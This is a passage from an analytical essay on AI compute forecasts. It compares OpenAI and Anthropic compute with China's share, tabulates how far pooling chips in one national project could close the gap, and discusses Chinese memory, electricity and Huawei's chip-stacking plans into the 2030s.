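Epoch AI estimates that the 1.7 million H100e OpenAI used at the end of 2025 made up 10% to 15% of the compute then running worldwide. OpenAI's total was nearly 90% of what China had at home. The real difference was smaller, because the Chinese figure includes chips not yet installed, while OpenAI's covers only running chips.

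OpenAI has probably pulled well ahead of China since then. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to increase their compute about fourfold in 2026. That would take OpenAI to roughly 7 million H100e, compared with 3.8 million for China in the "foreign memory and H200s" case. Anthropic probably started the year with over 1 million H100e, so a fourfold increase could take it past China too.

OpenAI reportedly forecasts data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. If the compute in each gigawatt keeps rising as it did between 2023 and 2025, 12 gigawatts would provide about 19 million H100e, or 15% of the world's 125 million. Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100e at that date, so this part of his forecast looks much more accurate so far than the part about China.

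No comparable figures exist for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's user database, *AI Chip Users* (2026), so far covers only American ones.

### How far can pooling make up for a smaller share?

Whether China can compete with the largest American developer depends on how much of its compute it puts into one project. The American leader's advantage is:

advantage = leader's share of world compute ÷ (China's share × fraction that China pools)

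This table uses 15% for the American leader at the end of 2027:

| China's share of world compute | Pools 50% | Pools 75% | Pools 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (*AI 2027*) | 2.5 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 7.8% (heavy smuggling) | 3.8 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 5.5% (foreign memory and H200s) | 5.5 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 2.8% (Chinese memory only) | 10.7 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |

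Pooling chips in one national project helps a great deal, but it doesn't add to China's total supply. If China had 5.5% of the world's compute and pooled 90% of it, the project would have about as much compute as if China had 12% and pooled 41%. Once the government has pooled nearly all of the country's chips, the project can grow only as fast as the national stock.

Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a project with half the leader's compute is about seven months behind in compute, one with a third is 11 months behind, and one with a sixth is about a year and a half behind. The lag in models could be shorter, because the AI Futures Project expects each side to keep learning the other's methods. But its forecast that China stays only three to six months behind assumed an American compute advantage of two to one or less, and three to one now looks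 more likely even if China pools 90% of its chips.

China could pool its compute without putting every chip in one building. Dean expects the leading company to spend only 20% of its compute on training runs by the end of 2027, with 35% going to research experiments, 22% to generating training data, 13% to serving customers, 6% to running AI researchers and the rest to monitoring. Generating data and running AI researchers are both inference, which Ascend chips handle better than training and which many separate sites could share. China could therefore use scattered and mismatched chips for much of this work and keep its best clusters for training.

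The government would still have to take chips away from other users. *AI 2027* puts 2 million H100e at Tianwan by February 2027, which would be over half of the 3.8 million in China at the end of 2026 in the "foreign memory and H200s" case. Many of China's chips sit in clusters of a few hundred or are busy serving customers. ChinaTalk estimates that China's existing AI services needed about 430,000 H100e installed in early 2026, or 11% of that total. Pooling 90% of the chips would leave slightly less than those services already needed, and nothing for growth.

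### Why the authors expect China to gain in the 2030s

These comparisons depend heavily on when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The AI Futures Project estimates that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period of rapid self-improvement would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, and its model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030 when it accounts for this.

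A delay of a year or two may not help China, because its share is likely to keep falling in 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM that year, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million. China's position improves only if the delay lasts long enough for its factories to catch up or for growth elsewhere to slow.

Dean thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. One reason is that it might have its own EUV machines by then, and the other is electricity. He expects AI in the United States to need about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2027, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity, which is manageable. Europe 2031's compute forecast projects that the world's AI data centres will draw about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with slightly under 70% of that in the United States. The US share would be close to a fifth of the generating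 capacity Dean projects for the country in 2027. China adds power plants much faster, so electricity is less likely to limit its compute.

Growth outside China may slow for other reasons. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute, measured by power, will grow only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that frontier companies can't keep quadrupling their compute for long without a dramatic change in the economy. Slower growth elsewhere would let China regain share even with modest factories. SMIC doesn't use EUV machines, so a shortage of them would not hold it back directly.

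China's memory supply should be much larger by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese manufacturers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make about 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is up to 20 times its 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled between 2028 and 2030, Huawei would make 6% to 9% as much as Nvidia in 2030.

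Huawei's plan for better processors also runs into the 2030s. Its method, called LogicFolding, stacks two or more layers of circuits so that more transistors fit in the same area without finer printing. The short wires between the layers also save power and time. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031 while using 5nm-class dies. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are outside US export controls, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses a similar technique.

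Huawei is starting with phone processors because large AI chips are much harder to stack. Both dies in a stack have to work. With Epoch AI's example yields, about half of two-layer stacks of small phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, while a phone chip produces about 10. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

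The AI Futures Project expects the US lead over China to depend heavily on how strictly the US government enforces its export controls. If enforcement stays as weak as it was in 2025, the project thinks a slight US lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or later. The first forecast now looks too favourable to China, because China's share of world compute fell even though large-scale smuggling continued through 2025.
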